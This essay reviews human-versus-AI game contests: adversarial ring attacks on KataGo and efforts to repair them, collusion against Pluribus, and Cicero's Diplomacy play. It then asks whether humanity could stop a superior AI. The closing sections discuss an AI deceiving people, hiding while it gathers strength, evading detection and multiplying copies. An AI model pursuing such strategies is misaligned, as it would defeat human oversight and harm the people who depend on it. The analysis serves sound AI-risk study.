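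DeepMind tried to find AlphaStar's weaknesses in StarCraft II before human opponents could. It trained the program in a "league" with three kinds of agent (KDnuggets, *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players*, 2019). All three began by imitating human games, and each added a frozen copy of itself to the league from time to time.

| Agent | Trained against | Purpose |
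|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all the frozen copies | To become the program that plays humans |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | To find flaws in the current main agents |
| League exploiter | All the frozen copies | To find flaws that much of the league shares |

In ordinary self-play, a program that always trains against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies, as if it learned to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again. The frozen copies guard against this because the program also has to keep beating its older versions.

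The exploiters did not need to be good at StarCraft in general. If an exploiter won with one strange attack, the main agents had to learn to stop that attack. DeepMind could also reset exploiters to their starting point, the agent that only imitated humans, so these could look for a new flaw instead of refining the attack they already had.

AlphaStar's games show one repair. StarCraft players often wall off a base with buildings, leaving a small gap for their own units. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, the professional player TLO points out a game in which AlphaStar plugged such a gap with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind credited AlphaStar's training, "especially" the exploiters, which punished imperfect walls.

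The league depended on what its exploiters happened to discover, and human players still reported weaknesses, such as poor scouting. The ladder results can't show how much the exploiters helped, because DeepMind did not enter a comparable version trained without them.

### Positions from KataGo's users

KataGo's users have helped repair it by reporting positions that it misjudges. David Wu, its developer, can start some self-play games from these positions instead of the empty board, and the network learns from the results.

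Wu used this method on the flying dagger, the corner sequence that Shin Jinseo later learned from KataGo and played against it. The release notes *Experimental Neural Nets* describe networks trained with 5 to 10% of their data from games that started from human and other outside positions. Some positions came with a "hint", an unexpected move that the search had to examine closely. Tony Wang, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo in 2022, later wrote that the flying dagger was no longer a reliable way to beat top programs.

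A developer can concentrate training much more heavily on one problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an attempt to teach KataGo a famous Go problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or its variations, and the other 30% were ordinary games included to preserve the network's general ability.

Individual reports usually lead to much smaller changes. In dhu163's forum thread *a rare katago l&d issue* (2021), a user showed a game in which KataGo misjudged whether a group of stones was safe. Wu replied that search, unlike human reading, is surprisingly bad at correcting such misjudgements, and offered to start one in a million of KataGo's self-play training games from positions in that game.

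In the thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, another user, sunshower, reported a mistake about a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone. KataGo still recommended a losing move after more than 500,000 steps of search, but an older network had no trouble with the position. The user wondered whether further training could introduce new blind spots. Wu called the mistake a misreading, not a true blind spot, and said he would see whether it was useful for training. This one example doesn't show how often a stronger network gets a position wrong that its predecessor got right.

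### Repairing the ring flaw

The misjudgement of ring-shaped groups was much harder to repair. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled that it was first noticed in 2020 or 2021. He tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo at the time and found the same error. The 2022 attack later exploited this error to win.

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made positions based on the attack. Online players found other arrangements that fooled the program, and Wu added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. At first the network improved mainly in positions just before the ring's capture, so an attacker could still set the trap well in advance. Wu explained that the learning had to "propagate backward". The network can judge an early position correctly only after it has learned how the later ones turn out.

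By May 2023 the repair worked against the original adversary. KataGo, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But the adversary started winning again after the researchers trained it further against the repaired network. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* extended this work to two later networks.

| KataGo network | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
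|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Attack with larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Attack with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares include the training that each attacker inherited from earlier ones. Wu had added positions from the gift attack and the retrained ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, yet the next ring attack did better. Nearly a year and a half of targeted training had therefore not removed the flaw. The attack's improvement doesn't mean the repair made KataGo worse, because the attacker was also new.

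The gift attack relied on a rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. The rule forbade that recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survived. KataGo had trained under this rule and received information about which moves it forbade. A human could avoid this by not offering the two stones.

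### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The researchers then tried a more thorough repair of their own. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary to beat the repaired KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

With at least a little search, each repaired version usually beat every adversary it had been trained against. But the ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth version at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. A separate adversary was trained with only 5% as much computing as the defender, and never against the earlier repaired versions. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repairs did help when KataGo searched more.

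All nine adversaries in the series attacked rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human, because an amateur defender can almost always capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. KataGo instead seems to have learned to recognise the particular rings it had trained on.

The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original network won 66% of its games against the final repaired one at equal search, an Elo gap of about 115 points. A developer whose users mainly want strong play and accurate analysis may not want to give up that strength to protect against an attack that few opponents will use.

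### Changing the network

Wu suspected that the flaw came from KataGo's use of a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a group's eyes and liberties has to spread along the group step by step. Wu had edited positions one stone at a time and found that the misjudgement appeared when a connection closed a group into a ring. He thought the network had learned a local rule for deciding whether stones were safe, and that the rule failed on rings.

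The researchers tested whether convolution causes the flaw by training a Go program around a transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals. An adapted ring attack still beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. Convolution alone therefore can't explain the flaw, and the researchers suspect self-play instead.

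A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers did better in a more limited test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that the average probability of a successful attack by the ring adversary fell from 70.4% to 23.9% with this design. But the researchers did not train a new adversary against it, and KataGo's May 2023 network had also done well against the original attack until the attackers adapted.

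KataGo's project site has since announced strong new networks, in March and April 2026, including a much larger one that now helps generate training games. There appears to be no published attack on any network newer than May 2024. Higher ratings don't show whether the newer networks can still be beaten by the ring attack, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks that may share the flaw. Shin's match doesn't show this either, because he never tried the attack.

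### What decides the race

Whether a repair holds depends largely on how many variations of the flaw it covers. The researchers stopped KataGo's early passing with a simple rule that forbade it to pass while it had legal moves outside its own territory. The rule covered every position in which KataGo might pass too soon, so the adversary could not get around it by arranging the stones differently. Nobody has written an equally simple rule that makes the network judge every ring of stones correctly, and adding training examples has worked only for rings similar to those examples.

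Each repair to Libratus covered one bet size but also made rounding more accurate for nearby sizes. Only a limited number of sizes were far enough from a known one to be worth exploiting, and three repairs a night could cover the ones opponents used most. In Go, stones can be arranged around a ring in far more ways.

In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. This favours the defender only if the attack never changes. A developer who wants to prevent future attacks must also do the computing to search for them, and must find every serious variant because an opponent needs only one. The researchers therefore want methods that use less computing to generate many different attacks to train against.

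They also suggest letting a program update itself while opponents are still learning to beat it, much as Libratus did. This would leave players less time to test and share what they find. It would work less well in a single decisive game, because players who had practised an exploit on a private copy could save it for that game, and the program could not respond until the game was over.

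## Several humans against one AI at the same table

Every contest so far had two sides, even when one side had thousands of members. In such games, an equilibrium strategy protects a program against any number of allies. It gives no such protection in a game where three or more players each play for themselves, because allies hold separate seats and can coordinate their play. Programs have done well against strong humans in two games of this kind, six-player poker and the board game Diplomacy, but the humans did not set out to ally against the program in either game.

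### How two players can beat a third

In the three-player coin game described earlier, a player who shows a different side from the other two pays each of them one coin, and choosing at random is an equilibrium.

When everyone does so, the other two both match a given player a quarter of the time, both differ a quarter of the time, and split half the time. The player's average result is

¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = 0

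If two of the players secretly agree on a random list of heads and tails before the game and both follow it, they always make the same choice. The third player then never collects anything and loses an average of one coin per round, while each ally gains half a coin. He can't predict the next entry on the list, so no strategy helps him, and a perfect program would lose as quickly as a beginner.

| How the two others choose | Third player's best average result | Each of the others |
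|---|---|---|
| Separately, at random | 0 | 0 |
| Both always show heads | 0, by also showing heads | 0 |
| Both follow a secret random list | −1 | +0.5 |

The allies profit only because their choices are both linked and unpredictable. If each tosses a separate coin, even a weighted one, they can't guarantee themselves any profit. But once they have the list, they don't need to communicate during the game.

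An equilibrium strategy can also fail when no players are colluding. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player computes a different equilibrium, they will probably end up unevenly spaced, and some will do badly.

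### What an alliance is worth in small poker games

*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) computes how much two allies can gain against a lone opponent in very small versions of poker. The allies can plan together beforehand but can't talk during play. In Kuhn poker, each player gets one card and there is one round of betting. Leduc poker adds a shared card and a second round. The table gives the pair's average winnings, in each game's own units, when both sides play as well as possible.

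| Game | Lone player acts first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 |

An alliance doesn't always help. It gains nothing in the smallest version of Kuhn poker, and in the other two a lone player who acts last still comes out ahead. But in both Leduc games the pair wins from every seat, so even a perfect lone player would lose steadily.

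The allies' plans can be fairly simple. In the last game in the table, with the lone player acting first, the best single plan guarantees the pair 0.245. If the allies choose at random between two plans and both follow the same choice, they are guaranteed 0.704 out of a possible 0.836. People could in principle memorise a few such plans. Finding them is harder, since one of these small Leduc games took an hour and a half to solve and six-player Texas hold'em is vastly larger.

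Players can also help each other without making a move that looks wrong. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) shows that, for some pot sizes, one player can shift profit between the other two by changing how often she bluffs, while all three still play an equilibrium. Over many hands with rotating seats, two allies can use this to favour each other.

### Five professionals and Pluribus

Two years after Libratus, Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by self-play, with each copy playing for itself, so its training included nothing like an alliance. In the main test, it played at a table with five human professionals.

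Thirteen professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker took part in the match against Pluribus. Five of them played on each of 12 days, for 10,000 hands in all. Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck. The standard error was 2.5, so the true margin could have been from about zero to nearly ten. A program that only broke even would have done this well about one time in 36.

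The professionals knew which player was the program. In *AI beats professionals at six-player Texas Hold 'Em poker* (Lu, 2019), Brown said that "we made no effort to hide who the bot was". The players could also recognise it by its speed, because it made its first few decisions in each hand instantly. Jason Les, who had also played Claudico and Libratus, said the players could use this knowledge to try to trick it, and that he tried everything he could to find a weakness.

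The organisers gave each professional a fixed alias, so players could track one another's habits without knowing who the other humans were. Lu reports that the aliases were meant to deter people who knew each other from teaming up against the program. Casinos and poker sites ban explicit collusion, but *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) points out that players can still signal to each other within the rules.

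The pay also gave the humans a reason to compete with one another. They shared $50,000 according to their results, an average of $1 per hand each, with a minimum of 40 cents and a maximum of $1.60. A professional who sacrificed chips to help another human would have earned less. Pluribus therefore beat five people who were also trying to beat each other, which is weaker evidence of its strength than beating five allies would have been.

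An alliance could have cancelled Pluribus's whole margin by improving each human's result by one big blind per 100 hands, because the program took its 4.8 big blinds from five people together. Five allies who shared their cards would have known ten of the 52, compared with two for Pluribus. If three of the ten were aces, for example, they could be certain that Pluribus did not hold a pair of aces. One ally could also have raised to make Pluribus fold when another ally was likely to win the pot. Nobody has measured how much such tactics would have earned, but an improvement of one big blind seems easily achievable.

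The secrecy also made it hard for the professionals to pool their notes, which the four who faced Libratus had done. They had fewer hands to study, as each played about 3,800 on average, compared with 30,000 in the Libratus match. More study might have helped, since Pluribus did not change while they played it.

In answers that gwern quotes in *Pluribus*, a Reddit discussion, Brown said the professionals had found no weaknesses in the program and did not expect to find any with more time. Another commenter there recalled a video call with one of the professionals, who thought the program was not that strong and "definitely had holes". Brown and Sandholm cite Pluribus's steady results over the 12 days as a sign that nobody had learned to exploit it. But by their own margin of error, luck alone could easily have made its results in the first and second halves differ by five big blinds per 100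 hands, so its advantage could have disappeared halfway through without showing clearly in the data.

The researchers also tested the reverse, with one professional playing against five copies of Pluribus. The copies did not know which player was human and did not adapt to anyone, so they could not deliberately gang up on the human. Facebook's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* (2019) reports that three professionals played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 2.3 big blinds per 100 hands. Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at this form of poker, lost only 0.5, with a standard error of 1.0. Pluribus was clearly stronger than most of its opponents, but Loeliger's result doesn't settle whether it was better than the best of them.

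Facebook acknowledged that the approach might not work in every multiplayer game, because poker players have little opportunity to communicate and collude. In Diplomacy, players have many opportunities to do both.

### How Diplomacy rewards alliances

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe in which seven players each control one country. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and can promise anything. Then they all reveal their orders at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

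When two units try to enter the same region with equal support, neither gets in. A unit can add its strength to another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to another player, so two neighbours who cooperate can break a defence that neither could break alone. Players therefore need allies to make progress.

They also have good reason to combine against a leader. Outright wins are uncommon, and in the league where Meta tested its program, unfinished games ended after a fixed number of turns. Each player's score was then proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. Suppose the leader has ten centres and the other six players have four each. The leader's share is 100/196, or 51%, and each of the others gets 8%. If four of them take one centre each from the leader, the leader's share falls to 21%, while each of those four gets 15% and each of the other two gets 10%.

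| Player | Centres before | Score before | Centres after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 51% | 6 | 21% |
| Each of four allies | 4 | 8% | 5 | 15% |
| Each of two bystanders | 4 | 8% | 4 | 10% |

Stopping the leader benefits all the other players, including those who don't help, so each would prefer that the others do it. Experienced players routinely form coalitions against the leader and usually drop them once the leader is no longer a threat.

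### Cicero's forty anonymous games

Meta's program Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league between August and October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the scores in a game add up to 100% and every point Cicero won lowered the human average. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

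It placed in the top 10% of people who played more than one game, and second among the 19 participants who played at least five. It was a very strong player, but at least one human had a better record, so like AlphaStar it was not clearly superhuman.

Earlier work had found that, in a version of Diplomacy without messages, a program trained purely by self-play was superhuman when there were only two players. It did badly with several humans because its play did not fit what they expected from a potential ally.

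To avoid this, Meta's researchers made Cicero plan with human habits in mind. It predicted each player's next move by assuming that the player was trying to maximise

U = u − λ × D

Here u is the player's expected score, D measures how far the player's choices differ from those of a model that imitates humans, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The imitation model used the messages exchanged, so a promise changed Cicero's predictions, but it changed them less if keeping it would clearly hurt the player who made it. Cicero then chose its own move with a much smaller λ, which left it freer to depart from human habits when doing so raised its expected score. A language model turned the plan into messages, and filters removed those that made no sense or revealed too much.

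Cicero also allowed for private deals between other players. It evaluated 1,000 combinations of moves they might make and gave more weight to those that fitted together the way coordinated human moves do. This would have given it some warning of an ordinary coalition. But it had learned what coordination looks like from games between humans, which would not include six players uniting against the seventh because it was a program.

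The human players in these 40 games had no such reason either, because they didn't know a program was playing. The website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but not that these games included a program. Players could not see one another's usernames, and the negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, which left little time to examine an odd message. Nobody wrote during a game that they thought a program was playing. One person said in a chat after a game that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts, but the suspicion did not spread.

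Bakhtin and colleagues hid Cicero partly to see whether it could pass as human. They also expected that players who knew it was in the game would try to identify it and then be biased for or against cooperating with it. They had seen signs of this in earlier games without messages, when several players said they had tried to find the program "specifically in order to attack it", though they often failed.

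As with AlphaStar on the ladder, anonymity made the test a fairer measure of ordinary play and kept the humans from organising. Cicero still faced the usual coalitions against a leader, so its score is better evidence than Pluribus's about play against temporary alliances. It is weak evidence about play against a lasting alliance, whose members would put the program's defeat above their own scores.

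### Whether an alliance would hold

In Diplomacy, the program's country starts with three or four units, and the other six countries have 18 or 19 between them. If all six allied and attacked it from the first turn, and kept their word, the program could not survive for long, however skillfully it placed its units.

The program's best defence would be to break up the alliance, and the coin game shows how it might do so. The excluded player loses one coin per round, but would gain half a coin by replacing one of the allies. The switch is worth 1.5 coins to him, and he could offer part of that to whichever ally changed sides. That ally would then earn more than the half coin the old partnership paid. The abandoned partner could make a counter-offer, and the bargaining might never end. In Diplomacy, a program could similarly offer to help one attacker take centres from another.

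Pluribus could not negotiate at all, and Cicero was not especially well equipped to turn allies against each other. Cicero accounted for how its messages would affect the current turn's moves, but not its relationships over the rest of the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero could win most games, but concluded that humans were still better at persuasion. Cicero's language model was small by later standards, so a program built on a current one might be much better at dividing allies.

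Organisers could remove most of the temptation to change sides by paying the humans jointly for keeping the program's score down. In six-player poker, five professionals who shared their pay and were allowed to coordinate would amount to a single team, and even perfect play might only limit the program's losses. To measure the effect of coordination, organisers would need about 22,000 hands with it and 22,000 without it, even with the same correction for luck. This assumes that the alliance exactly cancels a margin like Pluribus's and that the expected difference must reach two standard errors.

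## What these contests are taken to show about superior intelligence

Writers on AI use these contests as evidence about whether billions of people could stop a machine far more intelligent than any of them from getting its way. Some think the games show that having more people does little to make up for lower ability. Others reply that human power has always come from groups, or that skill counts for less outside a game. The contests give each side some support, but usually less than the writers suggest.

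### Counting brains in the 1999 game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used Kasparov's game against the World to argue that human thinking scales badly as more people are added. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he estimated that the 5,000 people who voted on a typical move had about 10¹⁸ synapses (connections between brain cells) in total and Kasparov about 10¹⁴. The World lost despite having thousands of times as many synapses.

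He thought the team's size helped, and wrote that it "played at a far higher skill level than their smartest individual players". He blamed the loss on slow communication. The players had only speech and writing, so an analyst who understood a position could not copy that understanding into a hundred other heads, have each examine a slightly different line, and then merge the results.

Counting synapses exaggerates the World's effort, because a few dozen people did most of the analysis and the other voters mainly followed advice. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that human organisations usually waste their members in this way. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". The World could also still have drawn at move 54 with the right queen move. By the same count, 5,000 people would then have held the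 champion, and that would have been equally weak evidence.

The recent crowd games better support Yudkowsky's view, since huge crowds lost to Levy Rozman and Judit Polgar. The draw with Carlsen is weak evidence against it.

The physicist Michael Nielsen drew a more hopeful lesson from the 1999 game, concluding that large groups can solve creative problems "well beyond the reach of any of them alone" (Nielsen 2007). This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, since a team can be stronger than any of its members and still weaker than one exceptional opponent. But both writers assume that the World outplayed its best member, which nobody measured. One chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought the crowd was irrelevant. He guessed that three grandmasters rated about 2500, conferring with a day per move, would be favourites against Kasparov. No contest has tested this. The five champions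 who conferred in Wuzhen lost, but AlphaGo was probably much further ahead of them than Kasparov would be of the three grandmasters.

### Which tasks a group can divide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do at all. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, he defines the third, collective kind as a system of many smaller minds that together think far better than anything in existence today, over a wide range of fields.

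In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, summarises Nick Bostrom's chapter. According to her summary, collective intelligence suits tasks that people can split into parts and work on at the same time. It also requires more communication, and a group can't finish a single step as fast as one very fast mind.

Choosing a move is hard to divide among several people, especially at speed. *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives the example that no number of people working together could play great chess at one second per move. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that several reasonably good StarCraft players sharing one army would lose to one very good player. AlphaStar's matches don't test this, because its opponents played alone. The crowd that had 30 seconds per vote against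 Hans Niemann fits the argument better, since it lost even though it had grandmaster-level moves to choose from.

The search for a flaw is much easier to divide among many people. Visitors to The International in 2017 could each try a different trick against OpenAI's one-on-one bot, and only one of them had to succeed. Several of the tricks worked. But in the Arena two years later, thousands of average teams achieved almost nothing, because the method that worked took great skill. A large group therefore helps most when its members can test ideas separately and any of them can carry out one that works.

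AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several psychology experiments that directly compared groups with individuals. In 1932 Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the problems that nobody solved, group members mostly rejected one another's wrong suggestions, which suggests that groups did better partly because their members corrected errors. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at a game like twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments compared people of similar ability, so they don't show how a group would do against someone far more capable.

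The economist Glen Weyl goes further. At an event covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he said that "superintelligence is already all around us", in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. If he is right, a powerful AI would have to contend with organisations that are already superhuman.

A commenter on the AI Impacts article objects that corporations keep making mistakes that outsiders can see. A company's share price often jumps when it finally drops a bad policy. The commenter argues that a grandmaster facing a modern chess program should expect that it "will not make any mistake that you can understand as a mistake". The ring attack on KataGo shows that this is not true of every superhuman program, because a competent amateur can see KataGo's mistake.

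*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish misunderstands some positions and still beats everyone, and that an AI with similar gaps could still win a struggle for control of the future. The argument holds when the weaker side can't reach the positions that the program misunderstands. In Go, people could reach such positions from an empty board, and they beat KataGo repeatedly.

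### Shared knowledge, chance and tools

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his comforts to other people's intelligence. She concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them.

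The spread of the ring attack is a small example of what Grace means, since players used a method they had failed to find in years of ordinary play. But KataGo's strength is a counterexample, because self-play took it past everything Go players had learned over many centuries, without it being part of their society.

A program can do this in Go because practice games are fast, easy to run and exactly like real games. Many other fields have no such substitute for experience. Yudkowsky expects AI to become very powerful, but he points out that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Grace's argument is therefore strongest where learning needs slow experiments or other people's cooperation. She concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

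In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that superior planning helps much over long periods. They think the real world is too chaotic for elaborate plans, so beyond some point, better planners can't predict events more accurately. They support this with Swedish army test scores. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much. This shows that people don't choose their leaders by test scores, but it can't show what a mind far outside the human range could do.

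Among these games, poker is the best test of how far chance protects the weaker side, and the protection is only temporary. At Libratus's average margin, luck would still have put the four humans ahead on about one day in five, but over 20 days they lost heavily. The weaker side would have better odds in a conflict decided by a few events that depend heavily on luck than in one made up of thousands of small contests.

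Barak and Edelman also argue that people would have AI tools of their own against a hostile AI, whereas they play a chess program unaided. Correspondence chess partly supports this, since players with engines draw most of their games, but the engines do most of the analysis. The attack on KataGo is more encouraging, because researchers found the flaw with a much weaker program, though they needed a copy of KataGo to train against.

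### When the larger side has more material

In a real conflict, the larger side would normally have more money, factories and weapons as well as more minds. A game gives the larger side no extra resources unless the players agree on a handicap. Miles has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

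The pseudonymous blogger titotal answered him with an experiment in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* Titotal, whose strength is about 1100 on FIDE's scale, played Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. The Elo formula puts titotal's chance in an even game at about one in 1.3 million. The table uses the standard values, in which a pawn counts as one point and each side starts with 39.

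| Stockfish played without | Stockfish's material | Titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Its queen | 30 points | Nine wins in ten games |
| Both bishops | 33 points | About half the games won |
| One rook | 34 points | One win in about 50 games |

With an extra queen, Titotal won by avoiding risks and exchanging pieces whenever possible, because each exchange made the extra queen matter more. An extra rook helped less because it starts in a corner and rarely matters before the endgame. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

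But the experiment measured Stockfish's skill at a task its developers had not trained it for. Stockfish assumes its opponent will reply well, so it sets few traps when it is a queen down. The developers of Leela later trained a version to start without its queen against strong but fallible humans. Gillen, who analysed its games in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), writes that playing it feels like playing while tired, and that more often than not it overcomes its huge disadvantage.

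This version of Leela has even beaten grandmasters, although the best humans can still beat it. An earlier forecast, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, valued a pawn at 200 Elo points and concluded that a grandmaster would reliably crush the program AlphaZero if it played without a queen. Its general point that "superintelligence is not omnipotence" still holds, because some handicap is always large enough for the human to win. But a margin of safety measured against one program may disappear against another that has trained to play at a material disadvantage.

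Shin's win with two extra stones shows that material can make up for a difference in skill. Kellin Pelrine's win after giving KataGo nine stones shows that a large lead doesn't protect a player whose opponent knows of a serious flaw in their play. In a real conflict, either side could have such a flaw.

### What a real conflict would change

Titotal lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the things that would favour the more intelligent side outside chess. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* adds that an intelligent side with few resources would avoid an open fight and instead look for allies, deceive people and gather strength in secret. Cicero's results in Diplomacy show that a program can win human allies, but Cicero started each game on equal terms with the other players, and later research found that humans were still better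 at persuasion. None of the contests let a program stay hidden while it gathered strength.

The rules also stopped both sides from cheating. Another commenter in *Can you offer more explanation for* notes that Stockfish can't alter the board or threaten its opponent, while a superintelligence might do either. The champions in Wuzhen, for their part, couldn't cut AlphaGo's power. Titotal stresses that people might be able to cut the power to an AI that still depended on them for electricity and computers, if they noticed the danger early. One reader replied that noticing the danger would itself be a contest of intelligence.

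The freedom to try again mattered even more. In OpenAI's Arena, humans lost hundreds of games before their first win, with no penalty for losing. In a single deciding game, an average public team would have had about a 0.6% chance of winning. But the program could also survive a loss. At Five's win rate, an AI that needed to win every encounter would have only an even chance of getting through 120 of them. The lesson of the Arena therefore depends on which side could survive a defeat. Many weak opponents could stop an AI that had to escape detection every time, but if it needed to succeed only once, they would have to stop every attempt.

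People also did best against programs they could study at leisure. An AI that researchers can copy and test before a conflict resembles KataGo, while one they can't examine resembles AlphaStar on the ladder, whose opponents noticed weaknesses but had no chance to use them.

Time limits worked against the humans in most of these games, and would probably hurt a large group more than an individual. Dota and StarCraft reward fast reactions, and even the World team of 1999 could barely gather its votes in a day. Politics and war often move slowly enough for people to confer, but a much faster opponent might not leave them time to do so.

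### An AI that can also multiply

The argument from numbers assumes that the humans have more minds, but developers could run many copies of an AI. Yudkowsky argued that if the World's members in the 1999 game had been AIs, they could have copied chess skill from the best player to the rest. Bostrom adds that copies could share memories and, because they are duplicates, might also share goals. OpenAI Five is a modest example, since its five heroes ran on copies of one network and coordinated well enough to beat the world champions. Unlike human allies, they did not have to negotiate or worry about betrayal.

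It is less clear that a crowd of AIs would be much more intelligent than one. Petter Holme, who studies networks, is sceptical in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He was responding to an essay in *Science* by James Evans and colleagues, which cites humanity's collective intelligence as grounds for expecting AI agents to become collectively superintelligent. The games give some reason for doubt. The eight engines that beat Stockfish by voting were different programs, so they could correct one another's mistakes. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't remove a mistake that every voter makes. Copies could still divide up a search, but that would be like giving one program more time to search, and KataGo's blind spot survived even a very large increase in search.

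An AI could also learn during a conflict, as Libratus did when it fixed flaws in its betting overnight, and could pass each lesson to every copy at once. People would then have little time to exploit the flaws they found. But some flaws take longer to fix, such as KataGo's ring flaw, which persisted through more than a year of targeted training.

Until such a repair succeeds, a method that beats one copy should work against all of them. Developers could reduce this risk by training each copy differently, but the copies would then share skills and goals less easily.
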